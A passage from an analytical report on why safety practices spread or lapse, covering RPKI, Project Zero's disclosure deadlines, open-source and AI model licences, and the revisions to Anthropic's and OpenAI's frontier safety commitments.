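Route-origin validation spread much further among the same kinds of networks. Networks announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and these announcements can be false, by accident or on purpose. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and accidentally drew in YouTube's traffic from around the world for about two hours.

RPKI, a system in use since 2011, lets the holder of a block of internet addresses publish a signed record of which networks may announce it. Other networks can check announcements against the records and reject any that conflict. The share of routes with a valid record rose from 54.0% in September 2025 to 70.3% a year later, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026).

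An address holder that publishes a record protects its own traffic, and the protection improves with every network that starts checking routes against the records. BCP 38 lacks this network effect. The records are also public, so anyone can see who has published one. IPinfo found that a typical route with a valid record reached 596 monitoring points, while one that conflicted with a record reached two. Some conflicting routes were probably local mistakes that would not have travelled far anyway, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the checks work.

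Networks that check routes against RPKI records still accept routes that have no record. A typical route without one reached 595 monitoring points, almost as many as a valid route. An address holder that withdrew its record would lose protection but no visitors, so RPKI adoption is easier to reverse than HTTPS adoption.

Its recent growth also owes a lot to China. The share of China's addresses on valid routes rose from 3.7% to 83.0% in a year, accounting for almost 60% of the worldwide gain in addresses. Outside China, the share rose by about five percentage points, slightly less than the year before. A few large state-owned carriers dominate China's internet, so a handful of decisions may have had more effect there than thousands of operators copying one another.

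### Deadlines for fixing software

When a researcher finds a security flaw in a company's software, someone has to decide when to tell the public. Publishing early may help attackers, but keeping the flaw secret gives the company less reason to hurry. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let software vendors choose the date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), a Google team founded in 2014 that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, after which it would publish the details even if the flaw was still there.

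Some vendors and researchers criticised Project Zero's 90-day deadline as too strict, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero firms up 90-day disclosure policy*, and in 2015 the team added a 14-day grace period for fixes that were nearly ready. Vendors nonetheless got faster. Google (2015) reported in February that they had fixed 85% of 154 flaws on time, though this count excluded flaws that were still unfixed. Willis (2020) put the share at 97.7% for 2019. By July 2025 the team had given 2,131 flaws a 90-day deadline and had published only 95 of them before users could get a fix.

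Project Zero needed no law, contract or permission to set a deadline for vendors to fix flaws. It only had to find the flaws and convince vendors that it would publish them. By 2025 it had extended the deadline in just 10 cases, and it applied the same rule to Google's own products. Vendors paid for the faster repairs, which benefited their users.

Project Zero's figures may overstate the benefit to users. The team acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come by delaying fixes for other flaws. It hoped more researchers would set deadlines, which would force vendors to fix all flaws faster.

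In November 2026 two organisations shortened the deadlines they give vendors, within three days of each other, because AI models now find flaws so quickly that attackers may discover the same ones. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports that Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year. Project Zero will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. It is shortening the deadline gradually partly because vendors warned that some companies might stop trying if they couldn't meet it.

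Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The company also disclosed that it had left some serious flaws unpublished past its existing deadline, and it gave the people responsible for that software another 30 days. A researcher can shorten a deadline without anyone's agreement, but the deadline puts pressure on vendors only if they expect the researcher to keep to it.

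### How the practices compare

| Practice | Who paid | Who gained | Who could exclude non-adopters | Was compliance visible? | What made reversal costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Site owners, though little once certificates were free | Visitors and site owners | Browser makers | Yes, on every visit | Warnings that drive visitors away |
| PCI DSS | Shops and other merchants | Cardholders, banks and card networks | Card networks, through banks | Mostly at yearly checks | Fines and the threat of losing card payments |
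| BCP 38 | Network operators | Victims on other networks | Almost nobody in practice | Rarely | Very little |
| RPKI | Address holders and networks that check | Address holders and people trying to reach them | Networks that check, but only for conflicting routes | Yes, in public records | Loss of protection |
| 90-day deadline | Software vendors | Software users | Nobody, but researchers could publish flaws | Yes, once the deadline passed | Publication of unfixed flaws |

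Frequent, simple checks seem to have mattered more to whether a practice lasted than the power to exclude those who ignored it. Card networks had more power over shops than Project Zero had over software vendors, yet shops complied less reliably. A browser tests a certificate automatically on every visit, and a network can check a route as soon as another network announces it. When an assessor inspects 200 controls once a year, a company has plenty of time to fall out of compliance between inspections.

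Five famous cases can't establish a rule, and other differences might explain the results. HTTPS, for instance, was cheap as well as visible. But BCP 38 at least shows that a practice can stall for two decades even when almost everyone agrees it is useful.

### Gatekeepers in AI

Cloud providers are probably the closest equivalent in AI to browsers and card networks. A developer without enough data centres of its own has to rent computing power, and the provider can refuse to supply it. A provider could, for example, require an outside audit before renting a developer enough chips for a frontier training run.

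A cloud provider that policed AI developers would have much more to lose than a browser maker. Chrome deals with millions of websites, so one site's objection to a warning has little effect on Google. Only a few companies train frontier models, and each spends enormous sums on computing. Many providers also have a stake in the developers they would be policing. Google sells cloud services and develops its own models, Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI. Project Zero's treatment of Google's products shows that a company can sometimes apply a rule to itself, but publishing a flaw in Chrome harms Google far less than holding back a model would.

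A developer could also switch providers, and Anthropic already uses several. Providers would therefore have to set similar conditions, but an agreement among them to refuse service could raise antitrust problems.

Chip suppliers have less control after a sale. Nvidia could refuse to sell to a developer that lacked a safety practice, but it can't easily take back chips it has already sold. The threat of refusal would become stronger as those chips aged and the developer needed better ones. It would have little effect on Google, which trains its models on chips it designs itself. Governments have used export controls to deny advanced chips to whole countries, though mainly for national security and not to reward careful developers.

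App stores come closest to browsers in that Apple and Google already review apps and remove those that break their rules. Apple removed the blogging service Tumblr from its store in November 2018 after child abuse images got past Tumblr's filters. Within weeks, Tumblr announced a ban on adult content across its whole service. An app store could put similar pressure on the developer of a chatbot that produced illegal images. It would have less influence over a frontier developer that sells mainly to businesses, which connect their own software directly to its models.

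None of these gatekeepers can easily stop people from running a model whose weights they have already downloaded. They also have no equivalent of the HTTPS certificate to check. A cloud provider can see how many chips a developer is using, but not how thoroughly the developer tested a model. Developers could attach to each model a signed record naming the outside evaluator that tested that exact version. This would at least let a gatekeeper detect a missing or outdated test, although a lenient evaluator could sign the same record.

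*Building Trust* (2024), by Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, suggests another reason why checks may be harder for AI. The paper distinguishes AI security from AI safety. A security flaw is present in the software from the start, even if nobody has found it yet, while a safety hazard can change as people use a model in new ways and society's expectations shift. Automatic checks therefore suit security flaws better than safety hazards.

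### Safeguards that slow the product

HTTPS also had the advantage of barely affecting the product. When Google made encryption the default for Gmail in 2010, its engineers found that encryption used less than 1% of their servers' processing power. Browser makers later supported HTTP/2, a faster way of loading pages, only on encrypted connections, so some sites became faster after switching to HTTPS.

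Some AI safeguards cost much more. A month of extra testing can delay sales by a month, and a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also turn away some biologists with good reasons to ask. Companies may put off such safeguards for a long time. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that security has often lagged years behind new technology, usually until a major incident forced the industry to act. In the six-developer example, HTTPS would have a low cost, *c*, and almost no loss of business to holdouts, *d*, while a safeguard that delays a release could have a high value for both.

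This is a strong objection to using HTTPS as a model for AI, but it doesn't explain all the cybersecurity cases. Filtering forged addresses takes no features away from a network's customers, but it still stalled. Vendors met Project Zero's deadline even though it took engineers away from other work. So doing little harm to a company's competitiveness was not enough to make a practice spread, and it was not always necessary. But none of the five practices required a company to hold back its main product for months, so they are weak evidence about whether AI developers would accept that.

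Safeguards that don't delay a release are better candidates for self-reinforcing adoption. Developers can protect model weights more strongly and report incidents without changing what customers receive. Anthropic found the cost of its bioweapons classifiers reasonable. Outsiders can test such classifiers by asking a model questions, so they are easier to check than a network's compliance with BCP 38, which recommends blocking traffic with forged source addresses.

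Public deadlines may transfer to AI misuse filters better than any practice that depends on a gatekeeper. A researcher who found a way around a filter could give the developer 30 days to fix it and then publish. However, the researcher usually needs an account with the developer, and the developer could close that account. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed that AI companies promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith.

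Publishing the details of a failure would sometimes be too dangerous, particularly if they showed people how to get instructions for a biological weapon. The researcher could then announce only that the filter had failed and how long the developer had known. Some failures might also take longer than 30 days to fix, because the developer would have to retrain the model. Anthropic's policy for software already allows more time for flaws that nobody can fix quickly. A deadline would not affect a developer that had skipped a test before release, unless skipping it left a flaw that an outsider could find.

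## What does open source licensing show about terms that pass to later users?

An open source licence lets anyone use, change and share a program's source code. Some of these licences also bind everyone who later receives the program. They are an unusual precedent for AI safety because their terms stay attached to the product, so no insurer or customer has to demand them again at each step. Several AI developers have tried the same method to forbid harmful uses of their models.

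### How copyleft works

Copyleft is a licence condition that requires anyone who passes on a program to pass on the same freedoms with it. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the programmer Richard Stallman first published in 1989. The Software Freedom Law Center's *Guide to GPL Compliance* describes its purpose as protecting later users by preventing proprietary improvements to a shared program.

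Suppose a company writes an invoicing program with 9,000 lines of its own code and a 1,000-line module that produces PDF files. Someone else released the module under version 2 of the GPL. Copyright law would normally forbid the company to copy the module, but the GPL allows this on certain conditions. As long as the company uses the combined program only in its own offices, it can keep its code secret.

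The company's duties begin when it sells a copy to a customer. According to the clause quoted in ifrOSS's *When does independently developed software have to be licensed under the GPL?*, anyone who distributes a work that contains GPL code must license it "as a whole at no charge to all third parties". The company must therefore offer the customer the source code of all 10,000 lines under the GPL. It can charge for the copy, but it can't stop the customer from changing the program or giving it away. A customer who passes it on must meet the same conditions.

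A company that wants to keep its code secret can write its own PDF module instead. If it uses the existing module but distributes the program without the source code, it loses its permission to use the module, and the module's author can sue for copyright infringement. A court in Munich enforced the GPL in this way in 2004 against Sitecom, which sold wireless routers containing GPL code. Whether the GPL covers code that a company writes independently depends on how that code interacts with the GPL program, which can be hard to judge.

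### Why a few standard licences won

Now suppose the invoicing program also includes a component whose supplier forbids anyone to publish its code. The company can't satisfy both licences, so it can't distribute the program. Moen (2007), in *Combining GPL and non-GPL code*, quotes Andrew Wilson, another member of a mailing list, who reached this conclusion about a closed-source network driver. Moen disputed Wilson's claim that the GPL makes people relicense code, but the practical difficulty is common.

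Two licences are compatible if someone can combine code under both while obeying each. *The GPL and License Compatibility*, in *Producing Open Source Software*, advises programmers to choose a GPL-compatible licence if they want others to mix their code with GPL code, because so much GPL code exists. This is a network effect, since every new GPL program makes compatibility more valuable. In 2001 the maintainers of the programming language Python changed its licence so that people could combine it with GPL software.

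A project that gave up compatibility could lose its supporters. XFree86 was a program that drew windows on the screens of Linux computers. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) recounts that in 2004 the program's creator moved it to a licence that was incompatible with the GPL. Other developers made a fork, a version that they developed independently, and called it X.org. The companies and programmers who had relied on XFree86 endorsed the fork, and XFree86's developers eventually abandoned the original.

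Custom licences also create legal work. A lawyer checking which of five licences are compatible has 10 pairs to compare, but with 50 licences there are 1,225. A programmer who picks a familiar licence spares everyone else that work. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) examined 131 million projects and found that the MIT licence, which is only a few short paragraphs long, covered 65% of those with a licence. But 83% of the projects had no licence, so most programmers who publish code attach no terms for later users to inherit.

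Defaults also affect which licences developers use. The ISC licence is 31 times as common in a large collection of software packages as on GitHub, according to *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026) by RedMonk, a firm of software industry analysts. RedMonk attributes this to npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages, whose setup tool used to fill in ISC automatically.

### The move away from copyleft

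Copyleft licences once covered most open source projects. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let people use code in proprietary products under a few light conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. RedMonk estimates that permissive licences overtook copyleft between 2014 and 2017. In its GitHub data, the permissive share peaked at 82% in 2022 and fell to 73% in 2025. That fall may come from a change in the sample, because data from package repositories show no similar shift.

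Part of the explanation is that copyleft's early lead owed a lot to a few very popular projects, such as Linux and the database MySQL. Jahanshahi and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that firms choose permissive licences so that they can bundle open code with proprietary code. But companies that earn money from services tend to favour copyleft, because it stops a competitor from building a secret improved version. Some large companies avoid copyleft code even when it's free. Google, for instance, forbids its engineers to use software under the Affero GPL (AGPL), a stricter relative of the GPL.

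Hosted software also weakened the GPL. In the invoicing example, the company could put the program on its own servers and let customers use it through a browser. The customers would not receive a copy, so the GPL wouldn't oblige the company to publish its changes. The AGPL closes this gap by requiring anyone who lets others use a modified version over a network to offer those users its source code.

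Compatibility probably helped permissive licences more than it helped the GPL. A programmer can put MIT code into a GPL or proprietary program, but can put GPL code only into a program that others may share under the GPL. People can combine code with more software when its licence demands less. A network effect can therefore favour weaker terms, which is a worrying precedent for safety practices that depend on shared formats or tools.

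Jahanshahi and colleagues found that projects were more likely to keep restrictive licences, such as copyleft, than permissive ones. Developers who choose copyleft may believe in their licence more strongly, but copyleft can also be very hard to remove. Thousands of people and companies own the copyright in parts of Linux, so anyone who wanted to release it under a proprietary licence would have to get their consent or replace their code. This is closer to lock-in than anything a single AI developer has promised, because no single participant can undo it.

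### Four companies that changed their minds

Open source terms have turned out to be much less durable in projects with a single corporate owner. Foster counted about 18 such projects whose owners had moved them from open source to more restrictive licences since 2018. The owners mostly complained that cloud providers such as Amazon were selling hosted versions of their software and contributing little in return. The table shows four of the best-known cases.

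| Software | Original licence | Restrictive licence adopted | Main fork | Open licence restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | AGPL | October 2018 | None that lasted | No |
| Elasticsearch | Apache 2.0 | February 2021 | OpenSearch, April 2021 | AGPL, announced August 2024 |
| Terraform | Mozilla Public License | August 2023 | OpenTofu, August 2023 | No |
| Redis | BSD | March 2024 | Valkey, March 2024 | AGPL, May 2025 |

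MongoDB wrote the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which Elastic and Redis later offered as an option. Goodwin's *Moving Away from Open Source* (2024) explains that a company offering SSPL software as a service must publish the source code of all the programs a user would need to run the same service. The licence allows hosting, but this requirement is so burdensome that many companies would rather pay for a commercial licence. HashiCorp, which owns Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud computers, chose a licence that restricts competing commercial use.

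Elastic and HashiCorp could change their licences because they controlled their projects and had the legal rights they needed over outsiders' code. Redis did not need those rights, because its permissive BSD licence already let anyone release later versions on different terms. The company promised in 2018 that the core of Redis would always stay under the BSD licence, but changed the licence less than six years later.

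The forks were possible because none of the four companies could withdraw the versions it had already released. Amazon built OpenSearch from the last Apache-licensed version of Elasticsearch. Valkey's developers started from Redis 7.2.4, eight days after Redis announced its new licence.

### What made a reversal costly

Redis lost much more than Elastic or HashiCorp because outsiders had been doing much of its work. Foster compared the number of commits, the sets of edits that programmers submit, before and after each licence change. In the year before Redis changed its licence, 12 regular contributors from other companies made 54% of its commits, and six Redis employees made 28%. In the six months afterwards, no outsider made five or more commits. Eighteen of Valkey's 29 regular contributors in its first six months had previously worked on Redis, so the fork started with people who understood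 the code.

Elastic's employees wrote about 96% of the new lines in Elasticsearch both before and after the license change. Terraform had only two regular outside contributors, who made 13 commits between them in a year. OpenTofu's developers had never contributed to Terraform and had to learn the code from scratch, even though more than 100 companies had signed a manifesto supporting them.

Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, also replaced Redis with Valkey as their default, according to Linuxiac's *Welcome Back to the Open-Source Family, Redis* (2025). RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey's developers had made commits slightly faster than Redis's in all but two months of the previous year, whereas most forks fade soon after they begin. AWS's *Valkey turns two* reports more than 100 million downloads of one packaged version, though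 Amazon's cloud business has an interest in the fork's success.

The executives who restored open licences describe their earlier move to restrictive ones as a success. Rowan Trollope, the chief executive of Redis, wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (2025) that the move had "achieved our goal", since Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with its community. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, called the experience painful but said it had worked, because Amazon was now fully invested in OpenSearch. Neither company fully returned to its earlier practice. Both adopted the AGPL, which requires more of cloud providers than their original licences did, and kept the restrictive licences as alternatives.

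The evidence on whether changing a licence pays off financially is weak. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) looked at MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent. Revenue kept growing at about the same rate after the licence changes as before. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, while HashiCorp's fell. But there were only four companies, and there is no way of knowing how they would have done under their old licences.

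HashiCorp's case suggests that an active fork doesn't always make a company reverse course. IBM bought HashiCorp for $6.4 billion in February 2025, and Terraform still had its restrictive licence in March 2026 (Massow, 2026, *OpenTofu vs. Terraform*). By then people had downloaded its fork, OpenTofu, 9.8 million times. *Terraform, OpenTofu and Pulumi* (2026) cites community surveys in which about 12% of practitioners used OpenTofu and another 27% were considering it. Most users apparently stayed with Terraform, and HashiCorp hadn't depended on outsiders to write its code.

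Dropping an open licence therefore hurt a company most when others could take both the product and its skilled contributors elsewhere. Customers of a closed AI model can't take the model with them. If Anthropic weakened its safety framework, they could switch to a rival's model, but they couldn't copy Claude and run it under the old policy. Employees can leave with their knowledge, as some Redis contributors did, but not with the model's weights.

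### AI licences that forbid harmful uses

In 2022 AI developers began adding restrictions on use to the licences of models that anyone could download. The best-known of these licences are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). Their behavioural-use clauses forbid, for example, using a model to harass people, spread disinformation or write malware. BigScience, an international research project, used one for its language model BLOOM, and the image generator Stable Diffusion carried another. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma have similar restrictions in their own terms.

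RAIL licences spread quickly at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found them on 1% of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024. Text-to-image models were the most common type to carry them, which the paper attributes to Stable Diffusion. This suggests that much of the growth came from people adapting one popular model, not from thousands of separate decisions to forbid harmful uses.

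The share of models under licences with behavioural-use clauses then seems to have fallen. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, put it at 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for conventional open source licences. If 12.1% refers to the roughly 650,000 models that had a licence, about 79,000 carried these clauses, almost twice as many as in January 2024. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found AI-specific licences on 19% of licensed models in April 2025, so the figure depends partly on which licences researchers include.

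Counting models also gives an obscure experiment the same weight as a famous model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) weighted licences by downloads and found that terms with acceptable-use policies were replacing unrestricted ones. But *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive open source licences, so restrictions on harmful use, though common, haven't become the norm.

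Developers can also easily drop these clauses from new models. DeepSeek's V3 model originally had use restrictions, but in March 2025 the company released an updated version under the MIT licence, which has none. Users had no reason to organise a fork in protest, because the new terms gave them more freedom.

Behavioural-use clauses can also be incompatible with other licences. The GPL forbids people to add restrictions when they pass on a program, so a developer generally can't combine GPL code with a model into a single work and then forbid certain uses of the whole. The clauses also vary. McDuff and colleagues ran a website that let people build a RAIL licence from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones, and its users created more than 300 licences in 14 months. The website made it easy to write restrictions that suited a project, but added to the number of licences that others had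 to understand. McDuff and colleagues found a lot of overlap in wording, which could make standardisation easier.

### Do the restrictions reach later users?

Like copyleft licences, many AI licences require people to pass the terms on. Anyone who distributes a model derived from Gemma has to include Google's agreement. Models derived from Llama 3.1 remain subject to Meta's rules on naming, attribution and acceptable use, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes.

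Most people who adapt a model keep its licence label. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared about 320,000 adapted models with the models they came from. Across licences of every kind, the label changed in only 15% of cases. When it changed, the new licence usually had fewer restrictions. The most common replacements for Gemma's terms were Apache 2.0 and MIT, neither of which forbids harmful uses.

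The restrictions mostly disappear when programmers build a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub. Among chains with a known licence at every stage, applications kept a model's AI-specific terms only 4.2% of the time, compared with 39% for copyleft terms. Permissive terms lasted through the whole chain in 95.1% of cases. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence with behavioural-use clauses, but 314 of the 321 sampled applications that used it and declared a licence had switched to a different kind.

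These figures don't show that 96% of applications broke the rules, because Jewitt and colleagues tracked licence labels rather than full legal texts, and an MIT label may describe only the application's own code. Some applications fetch the model from Hugging Face when they run, so they may never distribute it. The sample is also unusual, because only about 7% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. But a user who reads only the application's label won't know that the model's developer prohibited anything.

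Copyleft probably survives better because programmers have had decades to build tools for it, such as scanners that warn a company when its software contains GPL code. Similar tools could help AI licences. In a 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that found licence conflicts in applications and could resolve 86.4% of them by recommending a different licence. This suggests that many programmers overlooked the terms and could have complied without giving up the model.

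### Who enforces the restrictions?

A scanner can detect a model under a RAIL licence but not whether someone is using it to harass people. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking adherence as severely lacking, and small developers may have no way of knowing who uses their models. In a GPL dispute, by contrast, the evidence is often in the product itself, so someone who bought a Sitecom router could look for GPL code inside it.

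Even a large company can do little to stop a forbidden use once people have its model's weights. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool from an early Llama model. Meta's terms prohibited military uses, and the company called this one unauthorised. A few days later Meta said it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, which shows that a model's owner can also waive a restriction for users it chooses.

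Hosting sites can remove models that break a licence, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Hugging Face took down models relating to China's president, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face staff cited a clause in the underlying project's licence as a reason for a takedown. This is an example of enforcement, but it also shows that people can use licence terms to suppress politically sensitive material as well as to prevent serious harm.

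### Copying and conduct

A copyleft licence binds people because they need permission to copy someone else's code. Most AI safety practices don't involve copying. A developer that trains its own model needs no permission from Anthropic, so Anthropic can't use copyright to make that developer test for dangerous capabilities, protect its weights or hire an auditor.

Copyleft could be more useful for shared safety tools. Suppose a developer publishes a set of tests for biological weapons risks that would cost a rival $3 million to reproduce, under a licence that requires anyone who uses the tests on a model to publish the results. A rival that expects publication to cost it $1 million in lost sales will accept, but one that expects to lose $10 million will write its own tests or do without. It can write its own because copyright protects the test questions and code but not the idea of testing.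 The condition would therefore bind mainly the companies that would lose least by publishing their results, and it might also discourage others from using a good test.

Licence restrictions on downloadable models are also hard to enforce. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and forbid users to undo that training, but a user with the weights can privately retrain the model to comply with those requests. The developer can sue under the licence only if it finds out who did this.

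The permanence that protected Redis's users is a danger with AI models. If a developer discovers that a model it released can help people make weapons, it can put stricter terms on the next version, but anyone who objects can keep using the old one.

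## What leads developers to drop practices they had adopted?

A developer is most likely to drop a safety practice when keeping it is about to become burdensome and rivals have made no similar promise. The best-documented case is Anthropic's promise to pause training, which the company made in September 2023 and removed in February 2026 without ever having had to pause.

### How the pause commitment changed

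In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety rules. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote meant to avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk from its own acceptable. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

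The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to cover ordinary competitors. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company said it might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act. But it still promised to pause training if a new model became too capable for the company's existing security.

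Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and removed the general commitment to pause.

| Situation | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Use equivalent temporary measures or withdraw the model; pause training of models at least as capable | Delay in two cases that depend on competitors; otherwise "strongly consider pausing" |
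| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | Keep own safeguards, except in an extreme emergency | May lower own safeguards after admitting the risk and pressing for regulation | No promise beyond the company's own plan |
| A model needs protection from state-backed thieves | No detailed standard yet | A requirement at the highest threshold for AI research ability | A recommendation for the whole industry |

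Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, is the latest that METR lists. Small revisions since February have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees. It also added in April that it might pause in circumstances the policy doesn't list. According to Anthropic, this had always been true, so the addition clarified the policy without making it more binding.

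In the February version, Anthropic gave up a promise about much more expensive future safeguards, such as protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. It did not lower any safeguard already in use, and it still promises to keep its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two involve a "highly capable" model, which version 3.4 defines roughly as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that helps double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong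 evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs.

Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. If Anthropic had five close competitors and only four were careful, it would not have to delay. It also would not have to delay if all five were careful but one kept its safeguards secret. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a condition applies.

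In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it might lower if competitors didn't match them. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The six developers in the earlier example could settle into either all adopting the safeguard or all refusing it. An industry that starts without a safeguard may therefore stay without it, even if every company has promised to match the others.

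### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues mainly that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused while the others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

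Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version and had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, made the case in more detail. He thinks some companies just behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as a chance to overtake it, so a pause would not lead to a wider slowdown. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would prefer that all of them cooperate. In the six-developer example, such a company would refuse the practice no matter how many others had adopted it.

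A pause might still be worthwhile as a warning, but Karnofsky doubts it would work while tests are as inconclusive as Anthropic's were for biological weapons. He expects tests to remain inconclusive for a long time, and a company that paused in the meantime might seem to be raising a false alarm. He also thinks protecting against state hackers could require pausing for years. He preferred to change the policy early because a company that abandons a promise just when it becomes inconvenient sends a worse signal to its rivals. He also thinks rigid commitments had distorted Anthropic's safety work.

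Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to a similar conclusion. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the exception for competitors, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. They thought it better to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, was gloomier about the decision, telling TIME that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI capabilities (reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026)).

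These arguments are strong against a unilateral pause of several years but much weaker against a pause of a few weeks, which would require less sacrifice and give rivals little time to overtake. Anthropic could have limited its promise to pauses of a certain length instead of removing it. The prediction that nobody will follow may also be partly self-fulfilling, because rivals that heard the most safety-minded developer say that no one can slow down alone had less reason to expect others to join them if they tried.

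### Does a revisable promise bind anyone?

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to what the change implied about the old one. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that there would now be "no commitments, only statements of intent". He agreed that Anthropic shouldn't pause just because it had said it would, and he thanked the company for announcing the change before it had to act. But he argued that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another.

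Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the two sides disagree about whether it broke a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He also quoted an exchange in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic rebuked someone for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that he had only said the conditions for pausing were clear, not that they would never change. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for having made the promise.

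Some critics saw this as a repeat of what had happened before. Ruben Bloom recalled that in 2022 Anthropic employees told him not to worry because the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. After Anthropic did push the frontier, they pointed to the RSP. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, said he had never trusted the policy.

A company has some reason to keep a promise it can revise if revising it would be expensive. Suppose that breaking a promise to pause would cost a developer $300 million in lost staff and customers, and each month of delay would cost it $500 million in sales. The developer would then keep its promise only if the pause lasted no more than about 18 days. Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. Its policy led it to build classifiers against biological weapons, which it could afford. It dropped the next requirements when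 meeting them looked likely to hurt it far more than the embarrassment of dropping them would.

The pause commitment was never locked in, and it lasted 29 months. It was probably weakest in the situation it was written for, because a model capable enough to require a pause would also be unusually valuable to sell.

### How one company's departure licenses the next

OpenAI has a similar exception. In April 2025 it added to its Preparedness Framework that it might reduce its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first confirm that this had happened, then say publicly that it was adjusting its safeguards, and satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

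Clauses like this tie a company's minimum safeguards to those of its rivals, even if the companies have never made an agreement with one another. Suppose six developers each have safeguards that rate 8 on a scale of 10, and five of them have adopted OpenAI's rule that their safeguards must be stronger than the weakest rival's. If the sixth releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 3, the rule allows the other five to go down to 4. If the sixth later falls to 2, they may go down to 3. The least careful company can lower the minimum for everyone else, even if it has made no promises and the others regard it as reckless.

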